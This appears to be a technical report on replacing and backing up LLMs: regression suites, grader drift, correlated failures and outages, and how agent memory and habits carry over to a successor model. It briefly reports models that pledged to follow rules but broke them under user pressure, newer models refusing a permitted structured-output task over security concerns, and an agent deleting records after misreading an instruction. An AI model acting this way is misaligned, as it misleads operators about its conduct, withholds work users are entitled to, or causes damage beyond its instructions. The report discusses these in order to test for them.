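Graders need replacing too. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the model behind Verint's grader, in June 2026. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tests whether successive models, given the same prompt, grade search results as humans do. With one prompt, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade on 55.8% of items in one collection and 60.3% in another. Its successor, GPT-5 Mini, matched it on only 35.6% and 38.7%. The paper reports a 28.0% loss of correct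 judgements. This must be a share of all judgements, since agreement fell by more than 20 points, so GPT-5 Mini misgraded about half the items its predecessor had got right. With a different prompt, the same change of model slightly improved agreement.

A team that replaces its grader needs to measure the new grader's error rates. Otherwise, a change in the grader can look like a change in the model being tested. If the team has kept its hand-marked answers, it only has to run the new grader on them and count the mistakes.

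### Which candidates failed

Eleven models passed Verint's vetting, and the company tested one of them, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode both on and off. The table gives each model's estimated correctness relative to Claude 3 Haiku, in percentage points.

| Model | Internal questions | HotpotQA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Not compared | Not compared | Dropped for unreliable formatting |
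| Nova Micro | −9.3 | −1.3 | Dropped on correctness |
| Nova Lite | +0.7 | +2.4 | Dropped on correctness |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 | +3.4 | Dropped on correctness |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 | +7.2 | Dropped as too slow |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | +5.6 | +5.5 | Dropped on style |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 | +8.2 | Passed, not chosen |
| Nova Pro | +5.6 | +6.8 | Passed, not chosen |
| Qwen3-235B | +9.1 | +5.6 | Passed, not chosen |
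| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 | +4.8 | Chosen for file processing |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | +9.8 | +6.4 | Chosen as the main model |

Verint seems to have been stricter than its own rules required. Step 4 removes models that are measurably worse than the incumbent, but Verint dropped Nova Lite and Gemma because it could not be confident that they were better. Gemma's estimates were slightly above the incumbent's on both test sets. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that they may have eliminated some models unnecessarily because their test sets were small. Unnecessary eliminations matter more to a company that wants a backup, since a model that only equals the incumbent would be good enough.

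Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest correctness scores, but it was in a higher price tier and was unavailable in three of the four regions outside the United States that the paper lists. Verint instead chose Qwen3-32B, which was available in all four and was in the lowest price tier. Qwen3-32B could not process files, so Verint added Nova 2 Lite for that work. Both models typically answered in about 0.6 seconds, roughly half the incumbent's time. Because two models replaced one, Verint must now keep both under test.

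### Whether the old prompt still works

Verint had tuned its prompt to Claude 3 Haiku and expected to have to adapt it for a replacement model. For Qwen3-32B, it made one change, adding examples of correct output, which stopped the model from breaking the XML format. For Nova 2 Lite, it tried rewriting the prompt by hand, with Amazon's prompt optimiser and with MIPROv2, which searches for better prompts automatically.

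Verint's original prompt transferred surprisingly well, and none of the rewrites was clearly better on both test sets. Putting the key instructions in capitals seemed to help a little, but the gain could have been chance. The version from Amazon's tool lost 3.3 points on HotpotQA. One MIPROv2 prompt clearly improved results on Verint's internal questions, by eight points, but it raised the "I don't know" rate there from 2.1% to 7.5% and brought no gain on HotpotQA.

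The finding should encourage teams with short, well-defined tasks to test the old prompt before rewriting it. It probably applies less to agents. Verint's system answers one question from documents it has just received, while an agent may choose among dozens of tools over many turns. A small difference in how the agent interprets an instruction can affect every later step. The grading prompts that Yu and colleagues tested were also short, yet one transferred badly.

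### Problems that a small check can find

A team without Verint's resources can still learn something from a few dozen cases. Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts for login code, data validation and structured output, and ran each three to five times on Claude models from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They collected the responses by hand through Claude's website.

The database and login code that the models wrote stayed mostly stable, but their structured output changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra data that a receiving program would not expect. Some newer models returned empty JSON because of security concerns on a task that Haiku 3.5 had completed. A single score for code quality could easily have hidden these problems.

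The checks are too small to show how often such failures happen. If a model passes the same test five times, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence), because a model that fails that often would pass all five runs about one time in 20. Chishti and colleagues saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next. They suspect that Anthropic changed something without announcing it, but with so few runs, the difference may have been chance. They do not settle how many runs a team needs or where it should set its pass marks.

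### What models promise and what they do

Verint's test measured answers to questions, but an agent also makes decisions, sometimes while a user presses it to break a rule. Operators often assume that a successor given the incumbent's instructions and memory will decide the same way. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in 5,760 runs.

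They used three open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each received the same persona, a workplace assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and the same memory of three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners. The models then faced 96 test items from 12 regulated fields. Every model went through all the items five times under each of four conditions:

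- with the persona and memory;
- with the same persona and memory in a fresh session, to measure chance variation;
- without either;
- with both, plus a note that the agent's underlying system had changed but its values had not.

Each run began with a question about how the agent would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. The agent then chose from a list of actions in a specific scenario and responded to a challenge to its choice. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the agent's stated commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether its final choice followed the rules.

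| Model | Average stated commitment | Final choices that followed the rules | Effect of persona and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 4.90 | 93.8% | −0.2 points |
| Gemma | 4.98 | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek | 4.94 | 94.5% | +1.2 points |

The violation rates of GLM and Gemma differed by 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 6.2. Gemma and DeepSeek differed by 2.5 points (0.1 to 5.3), and GLM and DeepSeek by 0.7 (−1.8 to 3.5). Repeating the test on the same model changed its result by less than one point. The evidence for a difference between Gemma and DeepSeek is weak, because the interval barely excludes zero and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The difference between GLM and Gemma is more convincing. An operator who replaced Gemma with GLM would see violations roughly double, from 2.9% to 6.2%, even if the agent's instructions stayed the same.

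The models' answers to the opening question did not predict this. Every model expressed strong commitment, a score of 4 or 5, in every run. Kang and colleagues call the difference between promise and action the say-do gap. Because all the models promised to comply, the gap here is the share of final choices that broke the rules. A team that asks a replacement model whether it will follow company policy will therefore learn almost nothing about how it will behave. A harder question about a specific policy might have separated the models, but the researchers did not try one.

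The persona and memory clearly helped only Gemma, whose compliance fell to 91.2% without them. An instruction that keeps the current model within the rules may therefore have no effect on its replacement. The note about keeping its values made no measurable difference to any model.

These were multiple-choice decisions, so they are weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it has to work out its own course of action. The researchers also wrote the memory themselves and gave it to all three models. Memory that an earlier model wrote over months of work could transfer less well.

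### What a passing suite can establish

A test suite gives the strongest evidence about things that code can check and that come up in every request, such as format, response time and cost. It can also show whether the model answers common questions acceptably, provided that the team has measured its grader's errors and has enough cases. For rules about conduct, the suite gives evidence only about the situations and kinds of pressure it tests, and only if it checks the agent's actions.

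Rare failures are much harder to rule out. If a model passes *n* independent cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A perfect result on 300 cases is compatible with a failure rate of 1%, which at Verint's volume would mean 53,000 bad chats a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below about one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 cases with no failures. Few teams can grade that many by hand, so they have to focus their cases on the most harmful mistakes and watch the replacement closely after the switch.

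A suite that checks only final answers can also miss bad methods. Badagi and colleagues warn that an agent may reach a correct result by a faulty method that may fail the next time. For example, the refund agent might look up the wrong customer but still pay the right amount because both customers had spent the same. To catch this, the suite has to record the agent's tool calls and check them as well as the reply.

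Short test cases don't show whether a successor can keep a task going overnight or pick up work that the incumbent left half done. The team needs a live drill to find out whether staff can make the switch on a working day. Even for the cases the suite covers, a pass only shows how the model behaved on the day of the test. Providers can change a hosted model without changing its name, so the team needs to rerun the suite on a schedule, including on a fallback model that has not yet handled any real requests.

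## Do different models fail independently of each other?

A regression suite measures how often a fallback model fails on its own. A backup is useful only if it works when the main model does not, so an organisation also needs to know how often the two fail together. Their failures are correlated if they fail together more often than they would by chance. A second model protects well against loss of service, even with some correlation, but much less well against wrong answers.

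### The value of a second provider on paper

The inputs to this calculation are illustrative. Suppose that two providers are each down 0.5% of the time. An organisation that uses only one of them goes without a model for

*0.005 × 8,760 hours = 43.8 hours a year*

If the providers fail independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is the product of the two rates:

*0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or 0.0025%*

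A year has 525,600 minutes, so both would be down for about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from causes that stop both at once, which engineers call common-cause failures. This shared 0.05% counts in full. Only the remaining 0.45% of each can be multiplied:

*0.0005 + (0.0045 × 0.0045) = 0.00052, or 0.052%*

That is 4.6 hours a year, about 21 times as long as before, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. A third provider would save only about 11 minutes a year if the same causes stopped it too.

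Finally, suppose that requests to both providers pass through one gateway, which is itself down 0.1% of the time:

*0.001 + (0.999 × 0.00052) = 0.00152, or 0.152%*

The organisation now loses about 13 hours a year, two-thirds of them to the gateway. This is still less than a third of the 43.8 hours it would lose with one provider, if traffic switches at once and the fallback can handle it.

The 0.5% is close to the Claude API's reported downtime. On 26 August, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% uptime over the previous 90 days, or 11.7 hours of downtime. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% uptime for its APIs between December 2025 and March 2026. The two figures cover different periods, and OpenAI warns that its figure is an average over all models, subscription tiers and types of error, so some customers will have had worse service.

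### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that such outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

The table gives times in UTC. The Claude times come from Anthropic's status notices, and the Grok times come from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). For the OpenAI outage, the start time and cause come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and the end time comes from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status log.

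| Service | Began | Ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 (first notice) | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:00 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error |

OpenAI said it fixed the routing error at about 15:17, but its log shows elevated errors from 14:58 to 16:55. All three companies therefore had open incidents for 78 minutes, from 14:58 to 16:16.

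Whether chance could explain this overlap depends on what counts as being down. If three independent providers were each completely down 0.5% of the time, all three would be down together for about four seconds a year, and a 78-minute overlap would happen about once in 1,200 years. But partial failures, in which only some requests fail, are much more common. Anthropic's log for 12 to 26 August shows errors on its models for about 18 hours, or 5% of the time. If the other two companies had errors as often, which is a guess, a 78-minute overlap would happen by chance about once every 14 months.

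The evidence for a common cause is stronger for Claude and Grok than for ChatGPT. Their problems appeared within four minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. According to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, Anthropic rents Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's Memphis data centres. The Memphis outage may well have taken down part of Claude, but as of 4 September neither company had confirmed this. The large public clouds do not seem to have been responsible, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally.

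ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour later. ITPro reports speculation that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's explanation, a routing error, does not support this, but such an overload is a real danger. If thousands of organisations have automatic fallbacks to the same provider, an outage elsewhere will send all their traffic there within minutes, so two providers could fail together even if they share no equipment.

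For some customers, a second provider was little help that morning. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a log from Duke University's IT office, shows problems with the university's OpenAI services and, by 11:29 Eastern time, with Claude too. International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* adds that Cursor, a code editor that uses models from several providers, blamed its disruption on Grok and Claude. Customers who reached OpenAI's models through the API may have fared better, because OpenAI's notices describe errors in ChatGPT and Codex and do not mention the API.

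Google's Gemini was probably the best fallback. Some users complained of errors, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching incident in Google's service history. Google did report a problem with newly created API keys. A team with an existing Gemini key could probably have kept working, but a key created that morning might have failed.

### Which outages a second provider covers

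Two OpenAI outages in July show how the cause of an outage affects whether a backup would fail too. On 25 July, OpenAI made a configuration change that was incompatible with one of its internal services, and users had trouble logging in and holding conversations. No other company runs that service, so any fallback outside OpenAI would have covered the failure.

The outage on 23 July lasted nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced it to failed network maintenance at an outside infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic in one region. After an initial recovery, the provider's automatic defences against traffic floods disrupted the network again. There is no sign that these disruptions affected a rival AI company, but they could have affected any that relied on the same network in that region.

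An organisation that chooses a fallback by brand can easily miss such connections. Claude and Grok come from competing companies, but Anthropic rents computers from Grok's maker. These arrangements are often confidential and can change within a month. A buyer can ask each provider where its models run, but should still assume that some causes of failure are shared, as in the 4.6-hour estimate.

Models from a single provider share much more. Anthropic's log shows errors on more than one Claude model on seven of the 15 days from 12 to 26 August. An incident on 3 September affected models including Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8, which many customers had fallen back on when they lost Fable 5 in June, was one of the last two to recover. Anthropic's list of affected models, which it called exhaustive, did not include any Sonnet or Haiku model, so a smaller Claude model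 might have kept simple tasks going.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Doubts about whether separately built systems fail independently are older than language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. The method works if different versions fail on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986 and found that independently written versions often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, attribute these shared failures to programmers reading an ambiguous specification the same way, choosing similar designs and reasoning alike.

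Nogueira and colleagues repeated the test with programs written by twelve language models, which are much cheaper than teams of programmers. They used 224 contest-style problems, five programming languages and three ways of prompting. To decide whether two programs fail together too often, they compare the number of tests that both fail with the number expected by chance:

*expected shared failures = (failures of A × failures of B) / number of tests*

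The same formula works for a regression suite. In the earlier example with 100 cases, the incumbent failed 20 and the successor failed 15. If those failures were independent, we would expect 20 × 15 / 100 = 3 shared failures. The models shared 7, which is 2.8 standard deviations more by the formula Nogueira and colleagues use for the spread. This is fairly strong evidence that the failures are correlated.

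Part of such a correlation comes from the tests. Hard cases are hard for every model, so two models can fail them together without sharing a particular weakness. Nogueira and colleagues partly allow for this by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately. The cause of a shared failure matters less to an organisation, because the customer gets a wrong answer from both models either way.

Programs from different models failed on the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability (the share of problems on which every test passed) from 0.88 to 0.91. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised it to roughly 0.95, so the actual gain was 44% of the possible gain. The researchers also read the faulty programs and found that failures on different tests often had the same underlying cause.

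Mixing different models still works better than using copies of one model. In the data, groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. The choice of models also mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt, so asking one model to write the program in five different ways is a poor substitute for using other models. An organisation that plans to have programs vote should mix its models. It should also check that the added models are good enough, since a weak model can lower the group's reliability even if it fails in different cases from the others.

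However, the reply does not support the assumption of independence. Even in the better result, running five programs instead of one reduced failures only from 12% to 9%. The contest problems also had precise specifications and a single correct behaviour. Ordinary instructions to an agent are vaguer, and if models misread them in the same way, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, voting may help even less.

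### The same wrong answers

Two models can both get a question wrong but give different answers, which at least warns the user that something is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often that warning is missing. For pairs of models, it took the multiple-choice questions both got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong option.

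HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, has answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

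The 60% figure is the share of jointly missed questions on which two models gave the same wrong answer, not the share of all questions that both missed. It exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to pick them. Agreement between models is still a poor check. A company that accepts an answer whenever two models agree would let through about 60 of every 100 joint mistakes on questions like HELM's.

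More accurate models shared more of their errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data, two average models from different companies give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. The figure rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, while coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company and a shared underlying architecture each added about seven points.

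The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages may not hold for current ones. The trend is still a concern for anyone who wants a strong backup for a strong main model. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

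### Which differences predict fewer shared failures

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide than the company name. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured the difference between every pair of models in two ways. One measure compares the meaning of the responses. The other uses file compression, which shortens a text by finding repeated patterns. If *C* is the length of a text after compression, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

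*(C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)*

Suppose two responses each compress to 100 bytes. If they compress to 120 bytes together, the second adds little new information and the distance is 0.2, whereas a combined size of 190 bytes gives a distance of 0.9. Tieman and Markou remove the part of this distance that comes only from how often each character appears, which leaves differences in how the models arrange their text.

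They compared both measures with the models' shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Their score for shared failure is 0 at chance level and 1 when two models always fail together with the same answer. Unlike the comparison with random choices on HELM, it also allows for tempting wrong answers. Differences in meaning predicted almost nothing, as the score was 0.141 for the pairs with the most similar meanings and 0.139 for those with the least similar. By the compression measure, the score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different.

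Some kinds of diversity help, but even the most different pairs of models shared more failures than chance would produce. After adjustment for ability and meaning, the rank correlation between compression distance and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and only four of the ten benchmarks gave a clear result individually. This relationship is too weak to guide a choice between two particular fallback models. A team that has run a regression suite on both can count their shared failures directly, on its own work.

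### A good substitute may be a poor reviewer

Whether shared errors matter depends on what the second model is for. In an outage it replaces the first model, and its errors are a problem whether or not the first model would have made them too. Shared errors can make the change smoother, since the organisation is already used to dealing with them. But they make the second model less useful for reviewing the first one's work or retrying tasks that the first one failed.

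The regression suite with 100 cases shows both effects. The incumbent always fails 20 cases and the successor 15, and only the overlap changes.

| Failures in common | New failures after a switch | Incumbent's failures that the successor repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (chance level) | 12 | 3 of 20 |
| 7 (the earlier example) | 8 | 7 of 20 |
| 15 (the most possible) | 0 | 15 of 20 |

If the candidates are equally accurate, a team that wants to switch models with little disruption should prefer a fallback that shares many of the current model's failures, whereas a reviewer should share few of them. One model may not suit both jobs, and an organisation that uses its reviewer as its fallback loses the review just when an unfamiliar model takes over.

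The same problem affects automatic graders. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Hand-marked answers, as in Verint's tests, are the best protection.

A second model appears to improve availability far more than correctness. In the illustrative calculation, a second provider removes about 90% of the downtime even when a tenth of the failures are shared, or about 70% when the gateway's own failures are included. In the code experiment, four extra programs removed about a quarter of the failures. Outages are also easier to detect than wrong answers, because a failed call usually returns an error that the router can act on, while a wrong answer often looks like a right one.

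Shared errors matter most when an organisation drops a model because of its behaviour. If an agent deleted records after misreading an instruction, a model from another company may misread it the same way. The team should replay that incident and several variations on the successor before giving it the same permissions.

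## What happens to an agent's memory when its model is replaced?

Little is lost by replacing the model of an agent that handles each question separately, but an agent that has handled refunds for a year has accumulated records, notes on unusual cases and ways of working that nobody wrote into its instructions. The new model can use these only if the organisation still has them and the model can read them.

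### Who holds the state and who can read it

The easiest information to keep is what the organisation itself stores, such as source code, order records and full logs of the agent's sessions. Any model can read these files if they fit in its context window.

Many agents also write notes for later use, because rereading a long history on every turn is too expensive. A replacement model can read the notes too, but it can't recover facts that the previous model left out of them.

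Search indexes depend on a second model. An embedding model turns each stored passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The agent converts a question into a vector in the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest vectors, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An organisation can replace the model that answers questions without changing the index. But vectors from different embedding models aren't comparable, so an organisation that loses its embedding model has to rebuild the index with another one before it can search its passages again. A company that buys both models from one provider could lose them at the same time.

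Other state works only with the provider's help, even when the customer has a copy of it.

| State | Who holds it | Who can use it | What a successor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, records and session logs | Customer | Any model | Access and enough context |
| Notes written by a model | Usually the customer | Any model | Another source for whatever the notes omit |
| Search index | Usually the customer | Any model, with the same embedding model | That embedding model or a new index |
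| Conversations on the provider's servers | Provider | Programs that use the provider's API | A copy made in time |
| Encrypted reasoning and compressed history | Customer or provider | The provider's own models | The original transcript |
| Fine-tuned weights | Usually the provider | One model | The training examples and a new round of training |

### State that works only with the provider's help

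As of October 2026, OpenAI keeps each response on its servers for 30 days by default. A program can continue a conversation by sending the last response's identifier instead of the whole history. A customer who relies on this may have no copy of the history to give to another model. OpenAI also offers "conversation" objects, which have no 30-day limit.

Such storage can end even if it has no time limit. OpenAI's older Assistants API kept conversations in "threads" on the company's servers. OpenAI (2025) announced a year in advance that this API would end on 26 August 2026. Customers could copy their threads until then, but OpenAI said it would not provide an automated tool for moving them. The call that retrieved the messages no longer works. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* tells customers to use messages that their own applications stored, and gives no alternative for customers who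 stored none. This happened even though OpenAI retired only the interface and not a model.

Long conversations create another kind of dependence. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, OpenAI can compress it, which it calls compaction. OpenAI says this produces an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning into the next call and isn't meant for people to interpret. According to *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one form of compaction keeps the user's messages unchanged but replaces the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with the encrypted item. A customer who kept only the compacted version could show a replacement model what users had asked for, but not what the agent had done in response.

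OpenAI suggests that developers speed up requests by leaving out everything before the latest compaction. That is sensible as long as the developer saves the dropped material elsewhere. A gateway can't read the encrypted compaction item either. Vercel's gateway requires an OpenAI model for compaction requests. *Compact context*, from the manual for the Bifrost gateway, lists OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and xAI as supported, and requests to any other provider return an error.

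Customers also can't read the reasoning of most commercial models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that the company offers summaries but not the raw text, and that developers can receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back on later turns. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that access to earlier reasoning improves results and lowers cost. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes a failed attempt to read or alter the encrypted blocks.

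Even switching between one company's models may lose the reasoning, as happens when an older Claude model takes over from Fable 5.1. In the OpenAI forum thread *Using previous_response_id fails when swapping from reasoning -> non-reasoning models*, a user reported an error message saying that only the model that generated a reasoning item could receive it, although OpenAI may have changed this since. Open-weight models do give developers the raw reasoning, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms for the company's own.

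Fine-tuning trains a model further on a customer's examples, and the model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that make up the network. A provider that hosts the model normally keeps those weights, so the customer can take only the examples elsewhere. A customer who fine-tunes an open-weight model can keep the weights but can't simply add them to a different model. Either way, the customer has to fine-tune the new model and rerun the regression suite.

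### The same history in four formats

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well one model can use memory that another model wrote. They created 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions about matters such as direct facts, changes over time and contradictions. The answers were random codes, so no model could know them from its training and a program could mark them exactly. The researchers stored every history in four formats:

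- the full transcript, which the model read from start to finish;
- short passages in a search index, which returned the eight closest matches to each question;
- free-form notes, in which a model compressed the history to at most 128 KiB of text;
- fixed-schema records, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", in which a model filled in values but could not choose the fields.

Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each wrote a set of notes and a set of records. Each then answered questions from its own memory and from the other's. Goyal and Ray measure the effect of inheriting memory by comparing these two scores:

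*retained performance = (score with inherited memory − chance) / (score with own memory − chance)*

Chance is practically zero here because the answers are random codes. Qwen scored 47.19% with its own notes and 33.91% with Llama's, so its retained performance was

*0.3391 / 0.4719 = 0.72*

Qwen lost 13.28 percentage points, or 28% of its score, when it used Llama's notes instead of its own. Llama gained 9.91 points, or 26%, rising from 37.62% with its own notes to 47.53% with Qwen's.

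The fixed-schema records transferred between models with almost no change in scores. Llama scored 84.6% with its own records and 84.5% with Qwen's, while Qwen scored 98.8% with either set. The average change was about 0.04 points.

### Why the notes did badly

Goyal and Ray conclude that free-form notes are closely tied to the model that wrote them. Their scores suggest a simpler explanation:

| | Llama answers | Qwen answers |
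|---|---|---|
| From Llama's notes | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| From Qwen's notes | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Both models did about equally well with Qwen's notes and worse with Llama's, so which model wrote the notes mattered much more than which one read them. In a preliminary test, Qwen's notes contained 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's contained only 64.5%, although they were longer.

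To find where the losses came from, the researchers first gave the models the exact notes that held an answer, then gave them the original event instead. On average, models that used notes fell 58 points short of a perfect score. About 47 of those points came from missing or damaged information in the notes, four from failing to find the right note, and eight from everything else, including reading mistakes. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style didn't help, and Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites.

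The models scored 71% and 91% with the full transcript, far higher than either scored with notes. Most of the loss therefore happens while the current model is still in use, perhaps months before anyone replaces it. A team can check for this loss at any time by asking its current model the same questions twice, once with only the notes and once with the full transcript.

Before collecting their main results, Goyal and Ray recorded four hypotheses, each of which required an average effect of more than five points. The results did not support two of them, which predicted that notes would lose more than five points of retained performance when the writer changed, and that they would lose at least that much more than fixed records. Llama's gain cancelled out Qwen's loss, so both averages were slightly below zero. The study shows that inherited notes were much worse in one direction for one pair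 of small models, but not that they are worse in general.

The fixed records also succeeded in a test that suited them, because Goyal and Ray based the schema on the fields they had used to build the histories. Facts from real work fit a schema less neatly. A refund agent could store the order number, amount and reason in fixed fields, but it might also have learned that complaints from one warehouse usually turn out to be labelling errors, and nobody would have made a field for that. A reasonable design is to keep foreseeable facts in fixed records and everything else in the full log, with notes as a convenience that the team can rebuild.

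### Half-converted search indexes

Goyal and Ray also replaced the embedding model behind the search index with a newer version. Converting every passage raised accuracy from 42.6% to 54.5%, a gain of 11.90 points. Converting only half and leaving the rest in the same index raised it by 4.96 points, a 58% smaller gain.

The database reported no error because both versions produce vectors of 1,024 numbers. The half-converted index was also more accurate than the old one, so a team that sees the improvement may well assume that the conversion has finished.

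Full conversion cost about 1.3 cents per history and met the researchers' target in every case. A company with a large archive will pay more and wait longer, so it should build the new index beside the old one and switch when it is complete. It can also build an index for a backup embedding model in advance, which would avoid a rebuild if the current model's provider disappears.

Even after full conversion, the index found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time. It had no keyword search or second ranking step, so better systems would probably miss less. But a team should still check whether the search returned the right passage before blaming a new model for forgetting.

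### Repair with and without the full history

If the inherited notes are poor, the new model can try to repair them. Goyal and Ray set a target of 90% of the score the new model would get with memory it had written itself. They tried repairs with access to the full history and repairs with only the old notes.

| Change of model | With the full history | With only the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 34 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
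| Qwen to Llama | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Qwen's successful repairs cost a median of $0.76 per history. Without the full history, no repair reached the target in either direction, because a model can't restore facts that the notes no longer contain.

Llama failed even with the full history because every attempt hit the output length limit before it was finished. Llama scored 26% better with Qwen's unchanged notes than with its own, so it would have beaten the target on average without the repairs, which seem to have made the notes worse. A team should test inherited notes before changing them and keep the original version in case the repair fails.

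Keeping the full history also carries risks, because it may contain personal data and trade secrets that a short set of notes would leave out. Goyal and Ray recommend an encrypted copy with limited access and a schedule for deletion. That schedule should allow for the time it takes to notice a bad migration. If the agent uses some facts only at the end of each quarter, a log kept for 30 days could be deleted before anyone notices that the notes omitted them.

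The researchers tried using 20 fixed questions instead of all 160 as a quick check after a switch. The short test was off by about ten points on average, so it can catch a collapse but not a moderate loss. All the histories fit in both models' context windows. A year of real work would not fit, and longer histories may cause problems that this study could not detect.

### Habits that pass from one model to the next

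An agent's history also contains examples of how the previous model worked. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that successor models tend to imitate these examples, and called this effect behaviour transfer.

The researchers gave the agent series of connected tasks, each completed in a separate session. In one environment, the agent had to buy six compatible products within a shared budget. In the others, it planned trips for a growing group of travellers or answered questions by searching documents. They changed the model after about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the sessions. The successor received the full record, including the earlier model's reasoning, actions and results.

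The search queries in the shopping tasks show the effect clearly. With its own history, the small model Qwen3.5-4B used 3.82 words per query, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B used 8.18. Choi and colleagues measure how far a successor moves towards its predecessor's behaviour:

*shift = (successor with inherited history − successor with own history) / (predecessor with own history − successor with own history)*

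A shift of 0 means the inherited history changed nothing, and a shift of 1 means the successor behaves like its predecessor. When the small model inherited the large model's history, its shift was 0.94, so its queries grew from 3.82 words to about 7.9, closing most of the 4.36-word gap between the two models. When the large model inherited the small one's history, its shift was 0.85 and its queries shrank to about 4.5 words. It also checked its work and mentioned the budget less often.

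Successors generally did better after a stronger model and worse after a weaker one, possibly just because a weaker model leaves more wrong purchases behind. To test this, the researchers compared only runs in which both models had succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks. The differences shrank but kept the same direction. Past mistakes explain part of the effect, and imitation is a plausible cause of the rest, although the experiment does not prove it.

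### When a summary helps

Choi and colleagues then tried to limit the imitation by either removing the earlier model's reasoning from the history or replacing each session with a summary. The table gives the percentage of remaining tasks that the successor completed, averaged over the three environments.

| Change of model | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B to Qwen 27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
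| Qwen 4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 27B to Qwen 4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen 4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

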